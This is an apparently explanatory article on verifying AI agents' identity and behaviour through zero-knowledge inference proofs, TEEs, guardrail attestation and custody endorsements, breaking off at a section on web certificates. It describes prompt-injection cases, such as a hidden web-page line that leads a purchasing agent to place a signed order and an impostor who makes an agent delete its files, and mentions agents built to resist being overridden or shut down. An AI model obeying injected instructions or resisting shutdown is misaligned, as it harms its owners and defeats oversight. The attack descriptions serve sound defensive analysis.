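A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets someone check a model's answer without seeing the weights or running the model again. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. It then writes the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy them. Many of these systems encode the equations as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at d points at most, so if the checker picks one of F possible points at random, a false polynomial passes with probability at most d/F. In Solberg's system, F is about 2¹²⁴.

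Until recently these proofs were too slow for large models. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds for a network with only 61,000 parameters. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, needed 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds but gives up the usual cryptographic guarantee and reveals some weights to the checker.

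In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic partners presented FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds of one GPU's time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 72 to 94 times. Solberg's Sable, which appeared the same month, uses a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers, and a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running that version. The baselines differ, but both results are below the 100 times that Grigor and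 colleagues gave as the minimum.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proof size | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
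| What the proof covers | By default, one token | Every generated token and the random choices |

By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only the most likely next token after a given text, according to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test. Neither setting checks the random choices used to pick tokens or detects when the provider has cut a reply short. Sable covers all of this, but its proofs leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

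The software could also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that its protocol is secure. But Pogorelec reports that they don't promise their paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

Sable's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request would be trivial for an order worth €36,000. The bigger obstacle is that both systems prove answers from a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is too unpredictable. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. A model company would have to serve this version to its customers, since it couldn't reliably prove answers from the original.

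### Checking a random sample

FlashProve-Next, a separate project by Song, is meant to leave the ordinary model in place. The provider records each run and proves only randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing for normal rounding. If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong and the proof covers k random pieces, the provider escapes detection with probability (1 − σ)^k.

By default, σ is one half and k is 105 for each type of check, so one attempt to cheat succeeds with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even over 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of any success is at most 2⁻⁴¹. But the guarantee applies only to cheating that affects at least half of a reply's calculation or tokens, so a provider could skip or replace just under half in every reply. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 pieces per check and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching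 models for a whole request, affect far more than half.

That may be enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model. It is less reassuring for the pump order, because changing the single token "40" to "400" would be well within the limit. The prototype is also at an early stage, and one of its proofs for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

If the model company provided a full proof, the purchasing agent could list that proof in its identity document in place of the notary. The supplier would then no longer have to trust the company about which model answered, but it would still have to trust the TEE behind the price feed, because a forged price of €60 could lead the right model to place the wrong order.

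## What does a valid proof leave open about who steers the agent and how it behaves?

Suppose the purchasing agent passes every check described so far. The measurement matches the published release, the key and the connection match the quote, and the model company has proved which model answered. This proof only partly supports the conclusion that nobody at the manufacturer can influence the orders, and it gives the pump supplier almost no evidence that the orders will be sensible.

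### An account its makers couldn't open

On 29 October 2024, members of Nous Research, which develops open language models, and the Teleport team at Flashbots, an Ethereum research organisation, launched an agent called TEE_HEE on X. It ran in an Intel TDX virtual machine and posted every 30 minutes. Its creators wanted to avoid the kind of doubt that surrounded Truth Terminal. Nous Research argued that promising not to interfere wouldn't have helped, because people can't deliberately forget a password they have seen.

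The agent's Ethereum wallet was simple, because the program could create the private key inside the TEE. The X account was harder, because the developers already knew its password. The program took the account over in four steps:

1. The developers gave the program the login details of an email account. Using a web browser inside the TEE, the program checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed its password.
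2. It logged in to X and changed the password there too.
3. It linked the X account to that email address and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, since each could have let a developer back in.
4. It obtained an access token, which let it post through X's programming interface instead of the browser.

Right after resetting the password, the program obtained a quote with the account's name in the report data. The quote is evidence of the takeover only because the published code requests it after the reset, so a follower has to read the code to know what the name means.

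*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) reports that no developer could act as the agent during the run. This claim is about who could use certain accounts and keys, and is much narrower than saying that no person controlled the agent.

### Could outsiders check it?

TEE_HEE ran on dstack, and Phala's *truth of AI Agent* explains how to check its quote. A follower had to confirm that the TEE was genuine, the virtual machine started from a known image, and the image had no back door and loaded only the intended program. A configuration file named that program, and the quote covered the file's hash.

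The file also contained API keys, so the team couldn't publish it. Phala instead gave a zero-knowledge proof that a file with the measured hash named the published program at a certain position. The proof code that Phala printed checks only that line and the hash, so the hidden rest of the file could in principle have contained a setting that changed how the agent behaved.

The operating system image was also a weak point. Phala acknowledged that outsiders couldn't yet fully reproduce it from source. In the quote that Phala decoded, two of the three registers meant for the kernel and its first files contain only zeros, the value a register has before anything is added to it. A careful verifier would have had to check whether another field covered those files.

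By Phala's timeline, the team released the code about four hours after the agent went live. Someone had created a coin called $TEE within the first 90 minutes, and its nominal value reached $45 million. Early buyers had no way to check the agent. Nous Research said the experiment had no connection with any token. Phala overstated the evidence when it said the attestation data made this easy to verify, because the attestation quote and the code could help show that the bot didn't create the coin, but not what its makers did with their own wallets.

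### Who could still interfere

The developers had locked themselves out for only seven days. After that, the program printed the passwords to a debug log so that an administrator could recover the account or hand it to a new agent. On day eight, the launch-day quote would still have had a valid signature and the right account name, but the agent no longer had sole control of the account. A follower needed to know the quote's date and what the code did after that date.

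The host could turn the agent off at any time. The virtual machine had no remote login, but it ran on a single computer, which Nous Research pointed out the team could unplug. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to decide things for itself from its ability to keep running when someone wants it to stop. Modern agents can decide a good deal for themselves but often have little ability to prevent a shutdown, and giving them a wallet changes neither.

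X runs the login system, so it could still suspend the account or give someone else access. The email provider, Cock.li, was a less obvious risk. Whoever ran its mail server could presumably have requested a password reset from X and read the reply. The team chose Cock.li because its accounts need no recovery address and its password page is easy to automate. The team also considered running a mail server inside the TEE, which would have removed that risk. Nous Research suggests that platforms could run part of their own login systems in attested TEEs.

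A language model outside the TEE generated the agent's words. The team openly trusted OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models, to run the queries faithfully. If OpenRouter had been dishonest, it could have written every post without knowing any passwords. The developers had also chosen the agent's code and instructions before launch, and locking the developers out afterwards didn't undo those choices.

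For the pump supplier, the useful part of this design is sole control of the signing key. It has no reason to want the manufacturer locked out of everything, because someone has to correct mistakes, stop a faulty agent and pay the bill.

Some later projects try to remove the off switch too. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay for their computing, and create successor agents. An agent that runs out of money stops, but anyone can restart it with a small payment as long as the underlying blockchain keeps running. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) say that such an agent resists being overridden because of the infrastructure it runs on. If a customer complains, there may be nobody who can act on the complaint.

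### Genuine answers, chosen by the host

VET, the framework for proving each step of an agent's run, separates two goals. The first is to authenticate outputs, so a checker can tell whether a message came from the declared agent. Grigor and colleagues say they have achieved this. They describe the second goal, host-independent autonomy, as aspirational. It requires that a checker can authenticate every output it sees, and that the host can't significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means such as timing or suppression.

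The gap between the two goals can be large. Suppose the manufacturer wants an order for 400 pumps, and the agent produces one in only 5% of its runs. If the host runs the agent n times, the chance of getting at least one such order is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

Ten runs give the host a 40% chance of getting an answer it wants, and 45 runs give it a 90% chance. The supplier's nonce doesn't stop the host from choosing among runs, because the host can use the same nonce in every run. Logging every run publicly would expose the extra runs, but it couldn't force the host to deliver an answer it disliked.

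Withholding an agent's outputs matters most when other people depend on them. The host of an AI arbitrator could hold back a ruling until a deadline had passed. The host of a trading agent could publish only the agent's profitable decisions, or see each decision first, trade on it and then release it to followers. VET doesn't prevent any of this. It assumes that the host can observe, delay and reorder outputs, and it doesn't guarantee that they will be delivered.

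TEE_HEE's design was better in this respect because the program posted to X over its own encrypted connection, so the host couldn't read a draft and decide whether to publish it. The host could cut the connection or the power, but it wouldn't know which post it was stopping. However, OpenRouter saw the model's replies before the program did and could have chosen among them.

### Why an intact TEE doesn't stop prompt injection

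A TEE keeps the host from changing the program, but an attacker can often succeed by changing the program's input instead. An agent's language model decides which tools to call based on all the text it is given, whereas ordinary software follows fixed code and handles incoming text as data. Forough and colleagues point out that a malicious document can therefore redirect an agent without breaking any login or signature.

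Suppose the clerk asks the purchasing agent to compare pump prices. One seller's web page contains a line, invisible to human readers, stating that company policy requires an immediate order of 50 pumps from that seller.

1. The program fetches the page correctly and adds its text to the transcript.
2. The model reads the clerk's request and the hidden line together, takes both as instructions and proposes the order.
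3. The program confirms that 50 pumps at €90, or €4,500, is below the €5,000 limit.
4. It signs the order with the key inside the TEE.

In the toy example, the expected program is running, the register still holds 62, and the quote and the signature are both valid, but the program has carried out an instruction from the wrong person.

Blocking all outside influence would make the agent useless. The classical rule for integrity is that untrusted inputs must not affect trusted outputs, but *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) notes that a useful agent breaks this rule by design. For example, an agent told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email has to take the amount from the email. The paper therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The reference agent would pay Bob's invoice,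 but it wouldn't forward the company's passwords even if the email asked for them.

The paper applies the same idea to programs that run partly inside a TEE and partly on the host's machine. The reference version of such a program runs every function inside the TEE. A host that can't alter the protected code can still return a false value to it, much as a stranger can put a false instruction on a web page.

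Attacks of this kind have already happened. In the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, which Forough and colleagues cite, a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes how a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative rights to him. A TEE wouldn't have prevented either attack, because neither required access to protected memory. Code that accepted such commands only with the owner's signature would have stopped the impostor, and an attestation quote could show that an agent contains this code.

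Sealing an agent can also make a successful attack harder to notice. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a "hijacked authorized agent", which has valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. It sends data out through its encrypted connection to the model provider, where a company's usual monitoring tools can't easily interpret it. If the agent also runs in a virtual machine that no administrator can log in to, the operator is even less likely to see what is wrong.

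Attestation also does not detect flaws that existed before the program started. Forough and colleagues note that a model whose weights were poisoned during training will pass its checks and then run unaltered inside the TEE. An attested price service can still give false prices.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Filters and better training catch some injected instructions, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the decisive safeguard is limiting the authority a model still has after someone redirects it. It recommends giving an agent only the tools its task needs and credentials that expire soon, and requiring approval for actions with serious consequences.

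Attestation helps most with behaviour when ordinary code restricts what the agent can do, for example with a spending limit or a list of approved sellers. Persuasive text on a web page can't change what this code allows. A reviewer can read the code, and the supplier can use attestation to confirm that the agent is running it. In the example above, a list of approved sellers would have blocked the order.

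The supplier still has to consider what the rule covers. A limit of €5,000 per order allows eight orders of 50 pumps, totalling 400 pumps and €36,000. A monthly cap would stop that, provided the host can't reset the running total.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Many safety rules are too vague for simple code. A rule against harmful or false answers needs a guardrail that judges text, often with a second language model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* tests whether a developer can prove that such a guardrail ran while keeping the agent itself secret. The researchers, from the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro. Their design works as follows:

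1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program, which Nitro loads and measures.
2. The developer then loads the private agent into the wrapper. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so nobody outside needs to see its prompts.
3. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers through the guardrail. It does this by running a local model server, the only one that the agent can use.
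4. The wrapper uses output binding, with a hash of the user's question and the answer in a signed attestation document, Nitro's equivalent of a quote.
5. The user checks the document against the public code and the conversation.

The team simulated three kinds of cheating. Checks caught an altered line of guardrail code in all 10 trials, an altered byte in the attestation in all 100, and an altered answer in all 100.

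The speed tests used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki looks up factual claims on the web. The table shows average times in seconds.

| Task | Ordinary server | Inside the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Answer to the same prompts | 2.05 | 2.83 | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 | 20.41 | 28% |
| Answer to the same prompts | 1.93 | 2.41 | 25% |

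The paper gives the average increase as 34%, although the four rows average 30%. Times varied a lot between runs, so the exact figure doesn't matter much. Producing the attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. Renting the machine cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent, or roughly $140 a month instead of $8. A business selling financial advice could easily afford that, but a hobbyist might decide against it.

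### What the guardrail proof doesn't ensure

The researchers warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety. The proof would be equally valid when the guardrail was wrong, which happened often in their tests. Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Loki missed 19% of the false claims and rejected 39% of the true ones.

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can privately test misleading answers against it until one passes. The paper's example is a financial news agent that gives false advice along with a valid proof. The researchers suggest that users insist on guardrails that the wider community considers best practice. That would exclude weak guardrails, but the developer could test answers against the accepted ones too.

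The private agent is another risk. OpenClaw can run commands, so it might exploit a flaw in the wrapper to switch off the guardrail from inside the TEE, and the measurement would stay the same. The paper proposes letting developers supply only prompts, which can't execute anything themselves.

In one version, the agent offers a proof in the chat when a user asks an important question, but the hash covers the answer and not the question. A developer who relays the messages could ask the agent whether a government savings account is a reasonable place for $20,000, receive a "yes", and show it to someone who had asked about a new cryptocurrency. The main design prevents this by including the question in the hash.

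In these tests, the guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, also ran outside the TEE, on a service reached through OpenRouter, which the user had to trust. A fixed spending limit doesn't depend on an outside model, so for the pump supplier it is better to attest that limit than a model's check of whether an order looks reasonable.

### What the supplier has established

The table covers the case where the supplier has completed the full check on the purchasing agent, with a new quote tied to its DID, key and connection. It repeats the six earlier questions about provenance and adds one about behaviour.

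| Question | Does a valid proof answer it? | What the supplier knows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published it? | Yes, if the publisher signed the reference value | The program matches that publisher's release | Whether the publisher is honest |
| What code is it running? | Yes, for the measured files | The reviewed spending limit was there at startup | Whether someone has since exploited a bug |
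| Which model produces its answers? | Partly | The model's weights, if the TEE measured them | Which model a rented service used, without separate proof |
| What machine is it on? | Partly | The type of TEE and its patch level | Where the machine is and who can touch it |
| Who can steer it? | Partly | The host can't rewrite the measured code or copy a key that never leaves the TEE | Who supplies its inputs, chooses among its answers or can turn it off |
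| What has it done? | Partly, if quotes cover its action records | Which program wrote each record it shows | Which records are missing, and whether its inputs were true |
| Will it behave sensibly? | No | Which fixed limits apply to its orders | Whether the model makes mistakes or obeys a stranger within those limits |

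## What if the attacker owns the machine?

A company that rents a confidential virtual machine from Google relies on Google's guards to keep strangers away from the hardware. The pump supplier can't assume that anyone is guarding the purchasing agent's machine. The manufacturer may run the agent on a server in its own basement, where it can open the case, and the quote is supposed to protect the supplier from a dishonest manufacturer.

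This is normal on open networks. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) points out that many blockchain systems admit any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is. Chip makers design server TEEs for data centres and leave physical security to the operator, but many applications use the same TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. Three attacks published in 2025 exploited this mismatch.

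### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In each attack, the researchers put a small device called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research groups | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik |
| Servers affected | Those with DDR4 memory | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory |
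| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Main result | Reading and changing memory that SGX protects | Forged SGX quotes | Forged SGX and TDX quotes, and keys read from AMD confidential virtual machines |

The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven. According to Intel (2025), an attacker can use either Battering RAM or WireTap to target the keys that sign SGX quotes.

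The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes, according to the Ritual employee's essay, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The researchers demonstrated it against four blockchain projects: Secret Network, Phala, Crust and Integritee. They joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret seed that the network gives to its trusted machines. Their paper recommends that such networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted nodes.

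TEE.fail was more serious for current hardware because it worked on the processors that run TDX. Earlier research had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand electronics, and they say a hobbyist could do the same. The essay puts the attack time at about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts it at three. The difference would matter to an intruder in a data centre, but not to someone who owns the server and has no need to hurry.

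On a machine whose patch status was "UpToDate", the researchers extracted the key that certifies its quotes. They could then sign any quote on any computer, without a TEE. According to the essay, one forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

Chuang and colleagues used the attack on a test version of BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TEEs. They showed that a dishonest operator could read its secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. The same attack produced the forged quote, mentioned earlier, that Automata Network's contract accepted on a test network. Both were demonstrations by researchers and are not evidence that anyone has robbed a live network this way.

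A forged quote would defeat the pump supplier's full check. In the earlier toy example, a host that signed with its own key failed the check because the supplier expected report data of 51 and the genuine quote contained 29. With an extracted key, the host can forge a quote with the right measurement, 62, and report data of 51. The signature, nonce, DID and connection then all match, so the host can sign whatever orders it wants.

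### The graphics processor and the agent's own keys

As a result, the researchers could defeat NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors without extracting NVIDIA's signing key. They forged the main processor's quote, which is supposed to tie a graphics processor to its computer, and passed off NVIDIA evidence from a different computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

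Secret Network puts the graphics processor's nonce in the main quote, but that wouldn't help here, because a forger can write any report data. If the purchasing agent ran its model on such a machine, the supplier couldn't be sure which weights produced the order.

An owner may be able to steal keys from the TEE instead of forging a quote. On an AMD server with the newest protections, the researchers read signing keys out of a program inside a confidential virtual machine. They also took a Secret Network node's private key from its TEE and used it to get the master key that all the network's validators share. The manufacturer could also copy the purchasing agent's key from memory and sign orders elsewhere. The agent's quote would still be genuine, but the supplier would be wrong to assume that the key never leaves the TEE.

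### Why encrypted memory gives secrets away

The processor encrypts everything it writes to protected memory, but the encryption on current servers is deterministic. As long as the encryption key stays the same, the same data at the same address always becomes the same encrypted value. If a 3 at a certain address becomes 71, an observer who has worked out what 71 stands for will recognise it whenever it appears there again, without learning the key.

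Older SGX chips for personal computers avoided this by changing the encryption on every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave that up on servers so that it could protect a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing chips with a microcode update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

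Intel and AMD both say that their TEEs aren't guaranteed to prevent these attacks. Intel cites its 2021 paper, which said that this type of encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access. Intel therefore didn't plan to enter WireTap or Battering RAM in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. An optional integrity mode on its newer server chips gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the same position for DDR5 servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

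The companies said this in advance, and a cloud customer who trusts the data centre loses little. But the supplier can't tell from a quote whether the machine is in a data centre. The patch level doesn't help either, because no patch exists.

### An attack that needs only software

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a way to steal a signing secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, without any physical device. AMD's chips sign quotes with a key that depends on the firmware version, so a fully updated machine can prove it is updated. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the seed behind those keys.

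Guards and cameras do little to stop a software attack. A data centre can still prevent one by controlling who runs the host's software, but some providers rent out whole servers and let the customer install that software. The supplier should reject attestation quotes from Milan chips unless it trusts whoever administers the machine.

### A signed statement of who has the machine

Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, described the basic problem in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*: "We don't know where the hardware is". A custody endorsement is meant to fill that gap with a signed statement of who physically controls the machine that produced an attestation quote.

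Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, specify its format in a draft for the IETF. If the purchasing agent ran at a hosting company, the process would be as follows:

1. The hosting company reads the server's platform instance ID, a number that appears in the certificate Intel issued for that server.
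2. It signs a statement that the machine with this ID belongs to it, with a start date and an end date.
3. The supplier checks the agent's quote as before and takes the ID from Intel's certificate.
4. The supplier checks that the endorsement contains the same ID and that a company it trusts signed it.

This works even against someone with an extracted key. Suppose the manufacturer's basement server has the ID 52 and the hosting company's server has the ID 17. The manufacturer can extract the key from server 52 and forge a validly signed quote with any contents, but Intel's certificate for that key still contains 52, and the hosting company has endorsed only 17.

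The manufacturer could also sign an endorsement for its own server. The endorsement would be true, and the supplier would see from it that the attacker owns the machine. The draft leaves each relying party to decide which signers to trust. It also allows one company to sign on behalf of another, so the supplier has to check the signer as well as the owner's name.

An endorsement can remain valid after the endorser has sold the machine. The format has no way to withdraw a single endorsement, and Intel's software makes each one last five years by default. If the hosting company endorses server 17 in June 2026 and sells it in June 2028, the buyer could extract the server's key and pass as the hosting company's customer for another three years. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes and a factory reset when a machine changes owners. The reset gives the machine a new ID, which makes the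 old endorsements useless, but the seller has to remember to do it.

A manufacturer that uses a different DID with each supplier would also lose some of that privacy if all of its agents ran on one server, because their endorsements would share an ID.

POE is still new. In spring 2026, Benny_Intel's *Platform Ownership Endorsements* announced the first release of Intel's tool, which could extract the IDs but not yet produce signed endorsements. By September, according to Sakurai, Intel was shipping POE as part of its attestation software. The endorsement is sent separately from the quote, so the agent or the hosting company has to deliver it to the supplier.

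### Endorsements for other chips and clouds

POE covers only Intel processors. AMD has a signing key that identifies the cloud company running a machine, but appears to offer it only to cloud companies. Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a more general scheme called TEE Anchor. Under it, any organisation can sign an ordinary certificate for the unique ID of each of its chips, whether they come from Intel, AMD or Arm. The organisation can also publish a list of withdrawn certificates, so it could cancel server 17's certificate on the day of the sale.

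In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available. The scheme assumes that attackers can't get at the organisation's own machines, so it is no more reliable than the organisation's physical security and record-keeping.

Some cloud companies already identify their machines in other ways. Amazon signs Nitro attestations itself, and Microsoft's certificates show that a virtual machine is running in Azure. Google used to offer nothing comparable for TDX. The Ritual employee complained that he could start Google's published firmware in his basement and get a quote that looked just like one from Google's data centre. Flashbots says Google has since opened a public registry of its machines. A supplier can look up another ID from Intel's certificate in the registry to check whether the processor belongs to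 Google. A current list avoids the five-year problem, provided Google keeps it accurate.

### Sending witnesses to the data centre

Smaller hosting companies may be unwilling or unable to sign for their machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of blockchain and confidential computing companies, sends people to confirm that a particular machine is in a particular data centre and to record its chip ID in a shared registry. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists Phala, Secret Network, Automata and Flashbots among the members.

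The alliance held its first ceremony in late 2025 and attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, according to zkVerify (2025), one of its members. The witnesses gave the machines random challenges and checked their quotes on the spot. Adding a machine to the registry takes a majority vote of the members.

This is a reasonable way to check a few machines, but visiting every processor doesn't scale well. The supplier has to trust that the witnesses were careful and that nobody has opened the machine since they left. Several members also sell services that run on or depend on such machines, so they benefit from a long list. The alliance plans stronger levels with cryptographic evidence and continuous monitoring, but the essay reported in 2026 that only the visits were in operation.

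### Linking the quote to a second chip

One of those planned levels uses a second security chip, the TPM, which many servers have and which contains the measurement registers described earlier. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Flashbots, calls this design Data Center Execution Assurance. The cloud company can issue a certificate for each TPM in its buildings. The supplier then asks for a TDX quote that identifies the software and a TPM quote that identifies the cloud company.

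A dishonest host could get the two quotes from different machines. It could run the agent on a machine in its basement and forward every TPM request to a server it rents from Google. The design therefore ties the quotes together. On a virtual machine that the cloud company manages, both quotes cover the same startup files, and the supplier compares them. On a rented physical server, where the customer controls the host software, the TPM locks its signing key to the measured state of that software, and the agent's virtual machine includes a hash of that key in its own quote.

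The team built a prototype on Google's Intel servers and proved that the design resists a host that controls all the software. AMD's chips don't yet record enough measurements after startup for the design to work on them. A TPM quote takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, which is slower than TEE Anchor but hardly noticeable in a pump order.

The proof assumes that the attacker can't forge hardware signatures, but TEE.fail made such forgery possible. An owner with an extracted TDX key could perhaps write a false quote that matches the TPM of a rented server. The supplier can guard against this by also checking the processor's ID against the cloud company's list, but then most of the protection comes from the list.

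Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that some trust remains. They treat the data centre as a neutral third party, arguing that a cloud company that physically attacked a customer would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain. This argument is persuasive for a pump order, but less so for a fund that holds more money than the hosting company is worth.

### What the networks did

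According to the essay, every network that published a response to the attacks either already limited who could run its machines or began to do so, rather than accepting anyone with a valid quote. Secret Network now automatically admits machines hosted on Azure, because Microsoft vouches for them. Other machines must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote. BuilderNet already allowed only approved operators.

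Projects that rely on someone else's check are exposed in the same way. The TEE.fail paper named ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents, among the projects that lose their guarantees if Automata's contract accepts a forged quote. Several projects that use the contract add their own checks, such as lists of approved machines. An agent's users would have to find out whether the project behind it does.

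### When a government is the attacker

Guards keep thieves out of a building, but the building's owner still has to comply with legal demands. The essay's example is the national security letter, a US government demand for records that usually bars the company from telling its customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

The essay argues that legal pressure could defeat a TEE in two steps. First, a government could make the cloud company intercept data, since the company controls the network and the firmware around the TEE. Second, it could demand the root keys that Intel and AMD probably keep for the chips they sell, though the author calls this step speculative. The letter is also a weak example, because the essay defines it as a demand for records, and interfering with a running program goes well beyond that. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure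 enclave defenses* says it isn't clear whether a government could make a cloud company attack its own TEEs.

Spreading an agent over several companies in different countries makes a forged result easier to detect but a secret more likely to leak. Suppose three companies each run a copy, and each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. If the copies should all give the same result, one honest copy is enough to expose a forgery. It goes unnoticed only if all three companies are compromised, which has a chance of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if each copy holds the same secret, one compromised company is enough to reveal it, so the chance of a leak rises from 5% with one company to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, with three.

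Comparing copies works well for a fixed rule like a spending limit, but badly for the language model's choices, because those can differ even between copies that nobody has tampered with.

This matters for an agent that holds confidential files or arbitrates a dispute in which a state has an interest. It has little bearing on the pump order, since a government is unlikely to forge such an order.

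### Is this just trusting the big cloud companies?

A reader of the essay objected that its two halves contradict each other. The first half explains why people can't rely on TEEs, especially against a government with power over cloud companies, and the second recommends a handful of cloud companies. The reader asked whether the summary was "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" (GCE is Google's service for renting virtual machines.)

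The author replied that the first half claims only that current TEEs fail when the attacker has the physical machine. A cloud company's endorsement addresses that failure directly, because it shows that the machine is in the company's data centre. He accepted that this concentrates trust in a few companies, and proposed POE and Proof of Cloud as ways for other hosting companies to vouch for machines too. He also conceded that legal pressure remains a threat, and thinks only tamper-resistant hardware could remove it. Research on such hardware is under way, but it is years from production.

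The author has a stake in the answer because his employer, Ritual, is building a blockchain that uses TEEs and currently runs on Phala's dstack. He says his criticisms apply to Ritual too.

The reader is right that someone has to trust a company, but the TEE reduces what the company has to be trusted with. If the purchasing agent ran on an ordinary rented server, the manufacturer could change the program at any time, and so could many of the cloud company's administrators. With a TEE in a guarded data centre, the manufacturer can't get at the hardware, and a dishonest administrator would need to get an interposer past the guards or find a flaw in the firmware. This is a substantial improvement for the supplier, which mainly worries about the manufacturer.

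### What the supplier should ask for

For an order of four pumps, worth €360, an ordinary attestation quote is enough, if the supplier wants one at all. An attacker who bought $1,000 of equipment to cheat on one order of that size would lose money. But an extracted key can sign any number of quotes, new DIDs can be free, and three unpaid orders would cover the equipment. Forged quotes from one key all carry the same processor ID, so the supplier can make the attack unprofitable by limiting the total credit it gives to agents on any one processor to €500, unless a trusted company has endorsed that processor.

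An order for 400 pumps is worth €36,000. An agent with a €5,000 limit shouldn't be able to place it, so suppose the manufacturer has openly installed a version with a limit of €50,000 and the supplier has the new reference value. The supplier should now ask for more:

- The credit insurer's credential, or a deposit, to cover the payment.
- A custody endorsement signed by a hosting company that the supplier trusts and the manufacturer doesn't control.
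- A match between the endorsed ID and the one in the chip maker's certificate.
- An endorsement issued recently, or a lookup in the hosting company's own list on the day of the order.

The manufacturer may have good reasons to keep the agent on its own premises, such as cost or secrecy. In that case, the supplier should treat the spending limit as the manufacturer's promise and set the deposit accordingly.

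## How does this compare with conventional identity systems?

The pump supplier could identify the buyer's agent without a TEE or a DID. Web certificates, OAuth tokens and SPIFFE credentials cost less than an attested DID (a DID with a quote that ties its key to a measured program), and far more engineers know how to run them. The supplier can use these systems to learn which company sent an order and who approved it, but it would still have to take the manufacturer's word for what program is running.

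### Web certificates

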